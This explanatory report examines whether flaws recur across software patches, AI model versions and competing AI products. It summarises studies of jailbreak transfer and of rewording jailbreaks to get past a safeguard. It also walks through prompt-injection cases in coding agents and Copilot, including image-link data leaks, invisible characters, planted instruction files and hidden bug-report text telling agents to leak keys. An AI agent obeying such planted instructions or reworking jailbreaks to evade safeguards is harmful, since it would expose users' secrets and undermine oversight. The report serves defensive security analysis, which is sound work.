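Afonso and colleagues also counted how often an npm package had a flaw of the same type as one its developers had already patched. Through 2024, these repeats made up 1% to 10% of each year's advisories. The share rose to 14% in 2025 and 45% (125 of 278) in 2026.

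One package, the AI agent OpenClaw, accounted for 50 of the 125. Without it the share for 2026 would still be 34%. An advisory counts as a repeat if an earlier one concerned the same package and the same broad type of mistake, such as letting a user's input run as a command. The two mistakes can be in unrelated parts of the code, so a repeat isn't necessarily a variant of the earlier flaw.

The timing suggests that the repeats have more than one cause. In AI agents and tools, half of the repeats came within 11 days of the previous advisory. Many people are examining these new, popular programs at once, and the developers may also be using AI to write code that contains the same kinds of mistake. In older libraries, the median gap was 2.8 years, and most of the long-gap repeats appeared between February and May 2026. Afonso and colleagues think that large AI-assisted searches of old code could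 explain this, but they have no data on how people found the flaws.

If that explanation is right, many of these mistakes were already in the code, and the developers who patched the first one missed them. The increase would then reflect better searching rather than worse patching. A narrow patch would also protect software for less time than it used to.

### How long does a patch take to reach other products?

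Even a complete patch protects only the people who receive it. Many developers build products on other people's code, and they have to add each fix to their own products and pass it on to users. In the meantime, attackers can study any public fix.

Android phones depend on a long chain of this kind. Linux developers publish a fix for the kernel, and Google merges it into Android's common version of the kernel. Google creates dated release branches from this version. These are copies that then receive only selected changes. A phone maker builds one of the branches into its firmware, the system software that users install as an update.

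*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed the fixes for 17 serious Linux flaws along this chain. It counted each combination of a flaw and a branch as one case, so a single fix could count many times. In the 201 cases where a vulnerable branch received the fix, it arrived a median of 21.5 days after the Linux developers published it. Fixes took far longer to reach Google's own Pixel phones, with a median delay of 181 days in the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel 9 or Pixel 10.

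Both medians exclude flaws that were still unpatched, so they understate the delay. In another 196 cases, the branch either still lacked the fix or had reached end of support without it. Including these raises the median for branches to at least 71.4 days. On the phones, nine cases were still open when the study ended, after a median wait of 154 days.

Google maintains Android's kernel and also makes the Pixel, so most of the delay in these eight cases arose after the fix had reached Google. Even a company that has already applied a fix to one of its products can take months to apply it to another. The cases cover only two models from one manufacturer, so they can't represent Android as a whole.

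This is partly because a phone can receive regular updates and still miss a particular fix. One fixed branch became available on July 1, 2026, but the Pixel 10 stayed on an older branch until at least September 15. During those 76 days, Google released three firmware updates for the phone, two of which changed the kernel. In four of the eight completed cases, the fix reached the phone only because Google moved the phone to a different branch.

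Shehada and Qian suspect that nobody had marked many of these fixes as urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletins. In the three completed cases involving widely publicised flaws, the phones took a median of 96 days to get the fix after it was available in Android's kernel, compared with 161 days in the other five. The difference fits their explanation, but eight cases are too few to rule out others.

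When patches reach users slowly, attackers may not need to find a variant of the original flaw. In her review of 2022, Stone described several cases where Android users waited so long for a patch that attackers could use the published flaw as if it were a zero-day. The following year's review reported fewer such cases but said the problem continued.

### What allows a patch to spread

Shared code is the main reason one company's patch can help another. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in image-handling code shared by Chrome, Safari, Android and Firefox. The same correction would remove the flaw from all four products, so the vendors didn't each have to devise a defence.

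Copying a patch becomes harder as the code diverges. In Qi and colleagues' collection, about half of the CVEs with several patches needed them because the flaw was present in different versions or projects. Patches for the same flaw often looked quite different because developers had to adapt the same idea to code that had changed. In about a quarter of the cases with known dates, the first and last patches were more than a day apart, and in 60 cases they were more than a month apart. During that time, someone who read the first patch could have attacked the versions that were still unpatched.

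Version numbers let people check whether they have the flaw. An advisory can state that every release before a certain number is vulnerable, and a program can compare that with a list of what a company has installed. Charrier and colleagues recommend that organisations keep such a list, known as a software bill of materials, to find every product containing a vulnerable component. But the npm cases in which the attack still worked show that this system relies on someone having checked that the listed version is safe.

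A CVE number links a flaw to the affected versions and the patch. One number covered a memory leak in two packages derived from the OpenSSL encryption library, one maintained by Microsoft. Each maintainer wrote its own patch, but anyone looking up the number could find both. The 2023 image flaw had two numbers, one from Chrome and one from Apple, and Google's researchers had to work out that they referred to the same bug.

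A security patch is easy to miss when the flaw it fixes has no CVE number. In March 2024 the security company SonicWall fixed a flaw in its remote-access devices without announcing it or requesting a CVE. In late 2025 Google's researchers obtained an attack tool that still exploited that flaw, along with a newer one. Customers who had put off the 2024 update had no public warning that it fixed a security flaw.

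Finally, an update channel delivers the patch. It may be a self-updating browser, a package manager that fetches new library versions, or a phone maker's monthly firmware. The Pixel delays occurred even though the code was shared, the versions and flaws had numbers, and the phones received regular updates. Someone at Google still had to choose to include each fix.

Patches spread much less readily between companies whose code has a common ancestor but no common maintainer. More than 20 years ago, Apple and Microsoft each took a copy of Adobe's font software and developed it separately. In November 2014 a researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's copy, which Microsoft fixed the following year. In 2020 attackers exploited a very similar flaw in Apple's. Stone thought the Microsoft fix would have helped attackers find the Apple flaw, but she wasn't sure Apple should have been expected to act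 on it, since the companies had no shared project to pass the fix along. Companies that train separate AI models have even less to go on, because Apple's engineers could at least have compared Microsoft's fix with their own code.

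## Does a jailbreak that works on one model work on other models and later versions?

The jailbreaks that CERT/CC described in 2025 worked on chatbots from most of the industry, even though different companies' models have different weights. Software products, by comparison, share flaws mainly because they share code. If jailbreaks typically transfer this way, a company's list of reported jailbreaks is useful for testing its own next model and its competitors' models. Otherwise, testers have to attack every new model from scratch, and an old jailbreak will often fail on a new model even though nobody fixed anything.

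### An experiment with 150 small models

Commercial models differ in size, design, data and safety training at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Chang and colleagues therefore compared small models that differed in one respect at a time. They started with 75 base models from a public collection called DataDecide, each with 1 billion parameters, or weights. The collection covers 25 data recipes (choices of text sources and filters), with three pretraining runs per recipe. The three runs use the same text but different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of the training text.

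Chang and colleagues trained two versions of every base model on the same safety examples, in a different order for each version, which produced 150 models. They sent each model 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, and collected 20 responses to each prompt, about 9.6 million in total. An automatic judge decided whether each response was a refusal. If a model refused 5 times out of 20, its vulnerability to that prompt was 75%.

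To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between the models' vulnerabilities across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. With only 20 responses per prompt, luck affects every figure, so even two tests of the same model wouldn't match perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

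corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two full tests of it. The researchers estimated it by comparing the odd-numbered responses with the even-numbered ones, then adjusting because each half has only 10 responses per prompt. For example, if both models had a reliability of 0.95 and their measured correlation was 0.77, the corrected correlation would be 0.77 ÷ 0.95, or 0.81.

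In the next table, a prompt reliably breaks a model if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The carry-over rate is the share of such prompts that also reliably break a second model. For the last column, Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how often they worked on the other, relative to the first.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Carry-over rate | Success of the best prompts on the second model |
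|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% of the first model's rate |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The gap between the first two rows was also almost unchanged when Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data.

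Even an exact repeat of a pretraining run produces a model with partly different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. Graphics chips don't perform every calculation in the same order, so small differences build up during training. Models from these repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to that for models built on a single run.

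The data had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about half of the variation in the models' average vulnerability, though with a wide margin of error. A developer might therefore make its models harder to jailbreak by choosing better data, but still be unable to predict which jailbreaks will work on the next one.

### How useful is an old list of jailbreaks?

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has 100 prompts that reliably break its current model. It then pretrains a successor on the same data without fixing anything. At these carry-over rates, about 61 would reliably break the successor, and about 59 would reliably break a model that Birch trained on different data. Alder's list would be almost as useful to Birch as to Alder. In practice, Birch's model would also differ in design and safety training, which could make the list less useful.

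Some of the loss comes from the strict 90% threshold. Even on the same model, a prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% would succeed in at least 18 of 20 attempts only 68% of the time. This helps explain why models built on the same pretraining run have a carry-over rate of only 75% although their correlation is almost perfect. A prompt that misses the threshold can still be dangerous. If it works half the time, an attacker who can try it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

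The ranking of attacks changes more than these rates suggest. Many of the prompts came from 91 templates, each of which can be used with many different requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's, the order reversed in a new run about a quarter of the time.

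A company that tests its next model only with the template that worked best on the last one will therefore usually miss the most effective attack. Testing with the full list of templates is better, because some templates work well on most models and some requests are easy to get models to answer. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects, models from different pretraining runs had much less in common. Knowing which templates are generally strong is useful to another developer, but which combinations of template and request work depends more on the pretraining run.

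Releases built on the same base model are a different case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, because both use the same underlying model with different settings. The 0.984 correlation is consistent with that reasoning. However, Chang and colleagues varied only the order of the safety examples, and a developer may change much more between releases.

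### Small models and a lenient judge

The largest models in this experiment are far smaller than commercial ones. Larger models would have cost much more, since measuring the effect takes several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues found a similar effect in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but that doesn't show what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Their models also had simpler safety training than commercial ones.

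A second weakness is that the automatic judge often mislabeled refusals as answers. It put the models' average vulnerability at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered that to 27.8%. If the judge mislabels refusals of the same prompts on every model, those prompts will appear to carry over even though they never worked, so the carry-over rates may be too high.

The main finding appears to hold despite this problem. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's decisions. By their labels, models from the same run resembled each other more than models from different runs did. The difference in correlation was 0.156 by their labels and 0.203 by the judge's labels on the same responses. With only four models, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.29.

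Other jailbreak studies have the same problem, sometimes in a more extreme form. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged only by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged the content of the answers. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven well-known jailbreak methods whose inventors judged success differently. Some checked for refusal phrases, while others asked whether the answer broke a company's policy. Success rates from different studies therefore can't reliably show whether newer models resist old attacks. A fair comparison needs the same prompts, number of attempts and judge for every model.

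### Similar models break on the same prompts

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models that people use. The models came from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected 10 responses from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. Their judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was, which is a stricter test than checking whether the model refused.

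They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless instructions. A model represents each instruction internally as a long list of numbers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much these sets overlapped between the two models. Because the instructions were harmless, the measure didn't depend on how either model refuses dangerous requests.

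Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score over the 10 responses, and counted it as a success if at least one response scored 0.5 or more. They then tested how well strength on model A predicted success on model B. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on B had been stronger on A than a randomly chosen input that failed on B. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect prediction.

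Across the 380 pairs, counting each direction separately, similarity predicted transfer better for more similar models. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models. Some jailbreaks also worked on dissimilar models, so low similarity doesn't guarantee protection. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were Llama models.

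This measure concerns the ranking of jailbreaks, not the number that transfer. Strength on model A could perfectly predict which inputs work on model B even if only a handful do. A developer can therefore use the result to decide which of another company's reported jailbreaks to test first, but not to estimate how many will work.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Chang and colleagues found that shared data made little difference to which prompts worked, but their models all had the same design and safety training, so even the least related pairs were fairly similar. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models differ in data, design and safety training. Neither study tested the large closed models behind the main commercial chatbots.

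### Jailbreaks written for ChatGPT worked on its competitors

Older evidence comes from commercial chatbots. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested six models with some of the most widely shared prompts, which people had mostly written for ChatGPT. The table gives the share of questions about illegal activity that each model answered.

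| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak, on average | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 13% | 49% | 85% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 11% | 47% | 97% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 7% | 53% | 90% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 77% | 77% | 89% |

The averages are very similar for the first five models, although four organisations developed them. The most effective prompt may have differed between models, so the last column alone doesn't prove that a single jailbreak transferred. It also matters to ask the questions directly, because Dolly answered most of them without a jailbreak, which makes the jailbreaks' high success rate on it weak evidence of transfer.

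The same problem affects the averages over all 13 kinds of question. PaLM 2 answered 52.8% of the questions when asked directly and 55.5% with a jailbreak. Many of the questions were about topics such as political lobbying or financial advice, which models often discussed freely. Transfer was much clearer for requests that the models normally refused.

### A fix, or just a different model?

An old jailbreak can fail on a new model for at least three reasons. The developer may have made the model more resistant in general, or only trained it to recognise the reported prompts. Or the new model may have different weaknesses.

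Replaying old prompts can't distinguish between these. The prompts are on the list because they broke the old model, so their success rate starts high and has little room to rise. In the Alder example, 39 of the 100 prompts no longer work reliably, although Alder fixed nothing. If the successor is as vulnerable overall as the old model, about as many other prompts will have started working, but they aren't on Alder's list. Someone who looked only at the list would wrongly conclude that Alder had fixed more than a third of its jailbreaks.

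Two further tests that help are rewording the old prompts and searching for new jailbreaks with as much effort as before.

| What changed | Old prompts | Reworded prompts | A new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more resistant in general | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Takes much more effort |
| A safeguard recognises the reported prompts | Mostly fail | Often work | Takes about as much effort as before |
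| The model has different weaknesses | Many still work | Many still work | Takes about as much effort as before |

A developer could also compare the new model with a version of it that didn't get the fix. If the old prompts fail on both versions, the fix isn't why they fail. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because they don't have the unfixed version.

### How ChatGPT's known jailbreaks stopped working in 2023

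Shen and colleagues ran the first two of these tests on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had kept three dated versions available. The 55 prompts from the largest groups of related jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. By November, some of the strongest prompts had been public for months, and one had been online for more than 240 days.

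A specific safeguard seems to have caused the drop. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of Shen and colleagues' questions in all three versions, so it hadn't become more cautious in general. The November version even refused to answer "1 + 1" when the question came inside a jailbreak that no longer worked, which suggests that the safeguard recognised the jailbreak's wording, whatever the question. Shen and colleagues inferred that this safeguard existed, as OpenAI hadn't announced one.

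Rewording the prompts restored much of their success. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, depending on the type of rewording, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Beating a prompt's original rate usually took fewer than ten attempts. The fix blocked most exact copies, which would have stopped people who copied a prompt from a website, but it was much less effective against variants. A few lesser-known jailbreaks still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

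A safety classifier can miss more jailbreaks over time because attacks change, even if the model stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on jailbreaks from early 2023 and tested it on ones from later that year. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. It still caught more than 94% of the later jailbreaks, which suggests that most of them resembled earlier ones. Retraining the classifier every week, using its own decisions as labels, kept the share it missed to about 0.3%.

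These results assume that attackers weren't trying to get past the classifier. The changes in GPT-3.5 suggest that rewording can matter more when they are.

### Repeated testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested successive models from several companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, despite the companies' fixes.

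However, the effort required changed a great deal. In one comparison, the institute tested whether two leading systems released six months apart would help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

The first result clearly shows that a company hadn't fixed a known failure. The second result is harder to interpret because the institute doesn't name the systems. If both came from the same company, it had probably strengthened its safeguards between releases. If they came from different companies, the second company's system may always have been better protected. The time needed to break a model is still better evidence of stronger safeguards than a replay of old prompts, because a model that merely had different weaknesses should have been about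 as quick to break.

Newer models weren't always better protected. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent releases, while others took experts many hours to break. FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four commercial models found a similar divide. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance.

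The institute's tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 followed a similar course. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the system it received had a configuration problem.

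GPT-5.6 followed in July. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security vendor Penligent, summarises OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). According to this summary, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them. It would be useful to know whether each round's jailbreak was a variant of the previous one because OpenAI's fixes were too narrow, like the JScript patches, or whether each relied on something unrelated.

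### Old attacks on a new model

OpenAI also reruns old attacks itself. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the company uses regression tests to check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, generated by AI systems that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused most of them and did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

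OpenAI points out that the older models' lower scores were to be expected, since the prompts were designed to break such models. For the same reason, Astra would probably have scored somewhat higher than they did even without additional safety training.

Two features of the tests suggest that Astra's improvement is more than that. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra couldn't have done well on them just by recognising the style of attacks it had trained on. In a separate test, attacking systems talked to Astra directly and adapted to its answers. These attackers were also quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models had. This test resembles a new search, so it can reveal weaknesses that the old prompts miss. It is also demanding, because a model must withstand every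 attempt to pass. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time, independently of the others, would have a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of nearly 80%. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that drop, because in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a new run with the same data. The comparison is rough, though, because Chang and colleagues used general-purpose jailbreaks, and an attack built against one particular model may lose much more of its effect on the next.

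All of the jailbreak tests in the Astra card used the model without the classifiers that protect it in ChatGPT. The tests help isolate what Astra itself learned, but they don't show which old jailbreaks would work on the product, where an existing classifier might block an attack that would succeed on the new model alone. OpenAI built Astra's safeguards on the ones for GPT-5.6, which it had extended to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated testing found.

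A newer model can also improve on one kind of safety test while losing some of its predecessor's safe behaviour on another. The GPT-5.5 card gives results for nine kinds of difficult but ordinary request, such as those involving self-harm or extremism, with no jailbreaks used. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine. OpenAI considered most of the declines too small to be statistically significant, and it traced one of the largest to translation requests that didn't break its rules.

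Such changes are hard to track for long because the tests change too. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with a harder one, so readers can't compare later models' scores with those of earlier ones. OpenAI had a good reason to switch, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but running the old test as well would reveal a regression if a later model failed it. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from updated versions of those models and differ from what it published at launch.

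There is little public evidence on whether jailbreak fixes hold across successive releases. The best evidence that a fix held comes from OpenAI's tests of its own model, and the UK AI Security Institute's independent tests mostly concern new jailbreaks. Neither source tracks individual jailbreaks from version to version, the way CVE records track software flaws. Publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a company could report how many of its old ones still work on each new release without revealing them.

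### The same model in different products

A jailbreak that no longer works on a developer's model may still work in a deployer's product. Most deployers give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether ordinary system prompts affect jailbreaks. They used seven open models and three attack methods. For each attack, they changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personalities.

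In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful. In the most extreme case, the success rate of one attack on a Llama 2 model rose from 2% to 58%. Some personalities made attacks less successful, and the success rate of one attack on a Llama 3.1 model fell from 54% to as little as 2%. No personality was consistently safer. Park and colleagues also tested 15 role descriptions that users had shared online. The attack in that test worked 14% of the time without a role description, and adding one changed the success rate by anywhere from -10 to +50 percentage points.

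These models were fairly small, some were several years old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But if the effect also occurs in commercial models, a developer's regression tests would have to cover more than its own default settings, because a deployer could unknowingly undo a fix by giving its chatbot a friendlier personality.

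## Does the same prompt injection flaw recur in different companies' products?

A deployer's system prompt can change how well a model resists jailbreaks. The product's design matters even more for prompt injection, because the harm is limited by what the product reads, what it can do and how data can leave it. Companies make these design choices separately, but many are building the same kinds of product, such as email assistants and coding agents, so they may make the same mistakes.

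Public reports cover three cases in some detail. In August 2025, one researcher described flaws in tools from about a dozen companies. In April 2026, another showed that one kind of attack worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found ways to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The Copilot case helps test whether a flaw stays fixed within one company.

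### Why models obey text that they should only read

The products in these cases share the weakness that David C contrasted with SQL injection. Their language models receive instructions and data together, as one text. If a user asks an AI assistant to summarise today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to find a password and send it somewhere, the model receives that instruction in the same form as the user's request.

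Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model not to obey instructions between them. This helps, but because the model learns from examples, it may still obey instructions worded unlike any in its training.

Having the model ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't work, because many products have to act on such text. For example, a coding agent, in which a model edits files and runs commands, often starts from a bug report by a stranger, who may ask for a new test or a change to a particular file. An agent that ignored these requests would be useless, so it has to judge which ones its owner would approve of.

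A model that follows a planted instruction can do little damage if it has no access to private data or tools. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta", a term he coined, for the combination that makes data theft possible: private data, text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A company can therefore stop a particular attack by closing one route into the model or one route out of the product, but the model is still just as likely to follow a planted instruction that arrives by another route.

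### Fifteen products in one month

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report almost every day in August 2025 on his site Embrace the Red. Most of the reports were about coding agents. The site's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which name 15 products. The table groups these products by the kinds of flaw that Rehberger's titles and Willison's summaries describe.

| What an attacker could do | Products | Number |
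|---|---|---|
| Make the product leak private data | ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Cline | 10 |
| Take control of the agent or the computer it runs on | Codex, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Manus, Kiro | 9 |
| Plant instructions in characters that people can't see | Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf | 4 |

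The fifteenth product is an Anthropic tool that gives models access to files. Rehberger didn't publish a uniform set of tests, so a product missing from a row may still have had that flaw.

Many of the flaws within a row were also alike in detail. At least five products could leak data through images. In this attack, the model writes an image address that contains private data, and the software displaying the answer sends that data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Willison calls it a classic attack that researchers had already seen in dozens of systems. Amp and GitHub Copilot shared a different flaw, in which a planted instruction could make either agent edit its own settings and give itself permission to run more commands.

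In one case, Rehberger used a trick that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use in October 2024 to get the coding agent OpenHands to download and run malware ten months later.

OpenAI made the same mistake in two products. ChatGPT had a list of websites it treated as safe to load images from, and Codex suggested a list of sites that users could let the agent contact. Both lists included parts of Microsoft's cloud service where any customer can set up a server, so an attacker could rent space on an approved site. Rehberger published the two reports on consecutive days.

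The companies' responses varied. Amp's maker had fixed the flaws described in all three Amp posts, according to the posts' titles. Three other flaws, in Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, had CVE numbers. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that companies had fixed many of the flaws but that some companies were unresponsive. Willison found an "alarming number" of problems that companies hadn't fixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought that in most of these cases a fix would have made the tool much less useful.

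That explanation doesn't fit every flaw. Few users need their coding agent to read invisible characters. Willison says Google's Jules was vulnerable to them because it runs on Google's Gemini model. But a product can delete these characters before the model receives them. Amp's maker had fixed the invisible-text flaw in Amp by the time Rehberger wrote about it.

### One pattern in three coding agents

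Programmers use GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to store code and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can usually report a bug or propose a change on a public project. Many projects have an AI agent that starts automatically when someone does this, and the agent often has access to the project's passwords and keys. This setup brings together a stranger's text, private data and a way to publish the result.

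In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic that a stranger could take over its Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security flaws. Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and found that the same pattern worked on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case, planted text made the agent run commands and post secret keys on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. With Copilot, someone on the project first had to assign the bug report to the agent, but they couldn't see the instructions planted in it.

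Guan published the findings on April 15, 2026, as "Comment and Control". The next table draws on his account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Company | Bounty | Response to the report | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
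| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | First closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic paid a bounty in November 2025, five months before Guan went public, and GitHub paid one in March 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Projects still using an older version of one of these tools would therefore have had no official warning, and other companies building similar agents would have had no CVE or advisory to consult.

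Anthropic's and Google's changes didn't fix the cause. Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to read the keys, but he says another command gives the same information, though he didn't attempt a complete attack after the change. Google added instructions, but the model still has to weigh them against the attacker's text, and the agent kept the same tools. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets it needs. A code review agent with no ability to run commands couldn't have carried out this attack.

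Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the exposure of its keys a "previously identified architectural limitation". Both companies already knew their design had this weakness, and Guan's report told them about a particular way to exploit it.

### Later tests found the same weakness in more tools

Before Guan, a 2025 report by Daelman showed that strangers could hijack AI tools on GitHub through bug reports and proposed changes. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) cite that report in *GitInject* and ran a broader test, trying eleven kinds of attack on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each attempt, they created a temporary GitHub project, ran the real tool, and checked whether it had, for instance, leaked a key or overlooked a malicious change. Every company's tool was vulnerable to at least one serious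 attack.

All of these tools ran without a person approving each run, a step that would have given the owner a chance to stop the attack. Isbarov and colleagues also changed one setting in Google's tool so that strangers' contributions could trigger it while it had access to secrets. Their results therefore apply to projects that use such settings. Many projects on GitHub use these tools. A search in September 2026 found about 30,300 files that set up Anthropic's tool, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's.

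The most serious attacks exploited a design choice the companies shared. Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions from a project's owners, and they give this file more authority than an ordinary comment. A stranger could put such a file in a proposed change, and the agent reviewing the change would load it as if the owners had written it. Isbarov and colleagues note that leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in comments. That resistance helps much less here, because the product presents the stranger's file as trustworthy. Two of these attacks also worked on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Hugging Face.

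Some of the repetition arose because several companies' tools used the same standard GitHub component. It downloads a project's code for the agent, but it also left an access key in a file that the agent could read. Changing the component could protect all of these tools at once. The flaw involving instruction files would need a separate fix at each company, because each wrote its own software for loading them.

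A company that hears about a competitor's flaw might check its own product with a standard test and wrongly conclude that the product is safe. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those of three existing tests, which simulate an agent's tools instead of running them. Of 14 attacks that worked on the real systems, one test missed 10 and the other two missed all 14. For example, the simulated computers didn't contain the leftover key, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing to steal.

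Real attackers have tried this pattern too. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. In one attack, from July 2026, the attacker hid text in a bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, telling the project's agent to copy an access key to a place from which it could leak. The attacker hid the text using the same method Guan had used against Copilot three months earlier.

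Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against one small, fast model, and never succeeded against any of the models once the researchers removed the hidden comments. Better training and a simple filter can evidently stop many of the attacks that people now attempt. But these attacks were fixed texts and, as with old jailbreaks, resisting them doesn't show how a model would do against someone who keeps adapting the wording.

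### Data leaks in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot to organisations and offers a separate assistant, Copilot Personal, to consumers. Microsoft 365 Copilot can read an employee's emails and files, so a successful prompt injection can expose anything that employee can access. Outside researchers have found a series of such flaws.

| Flaw | Product | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Fixed |
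|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | A link that the user had to click | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | An image loaded through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link that filled in a prompt | Web requests made by Copilot | January 2026 |
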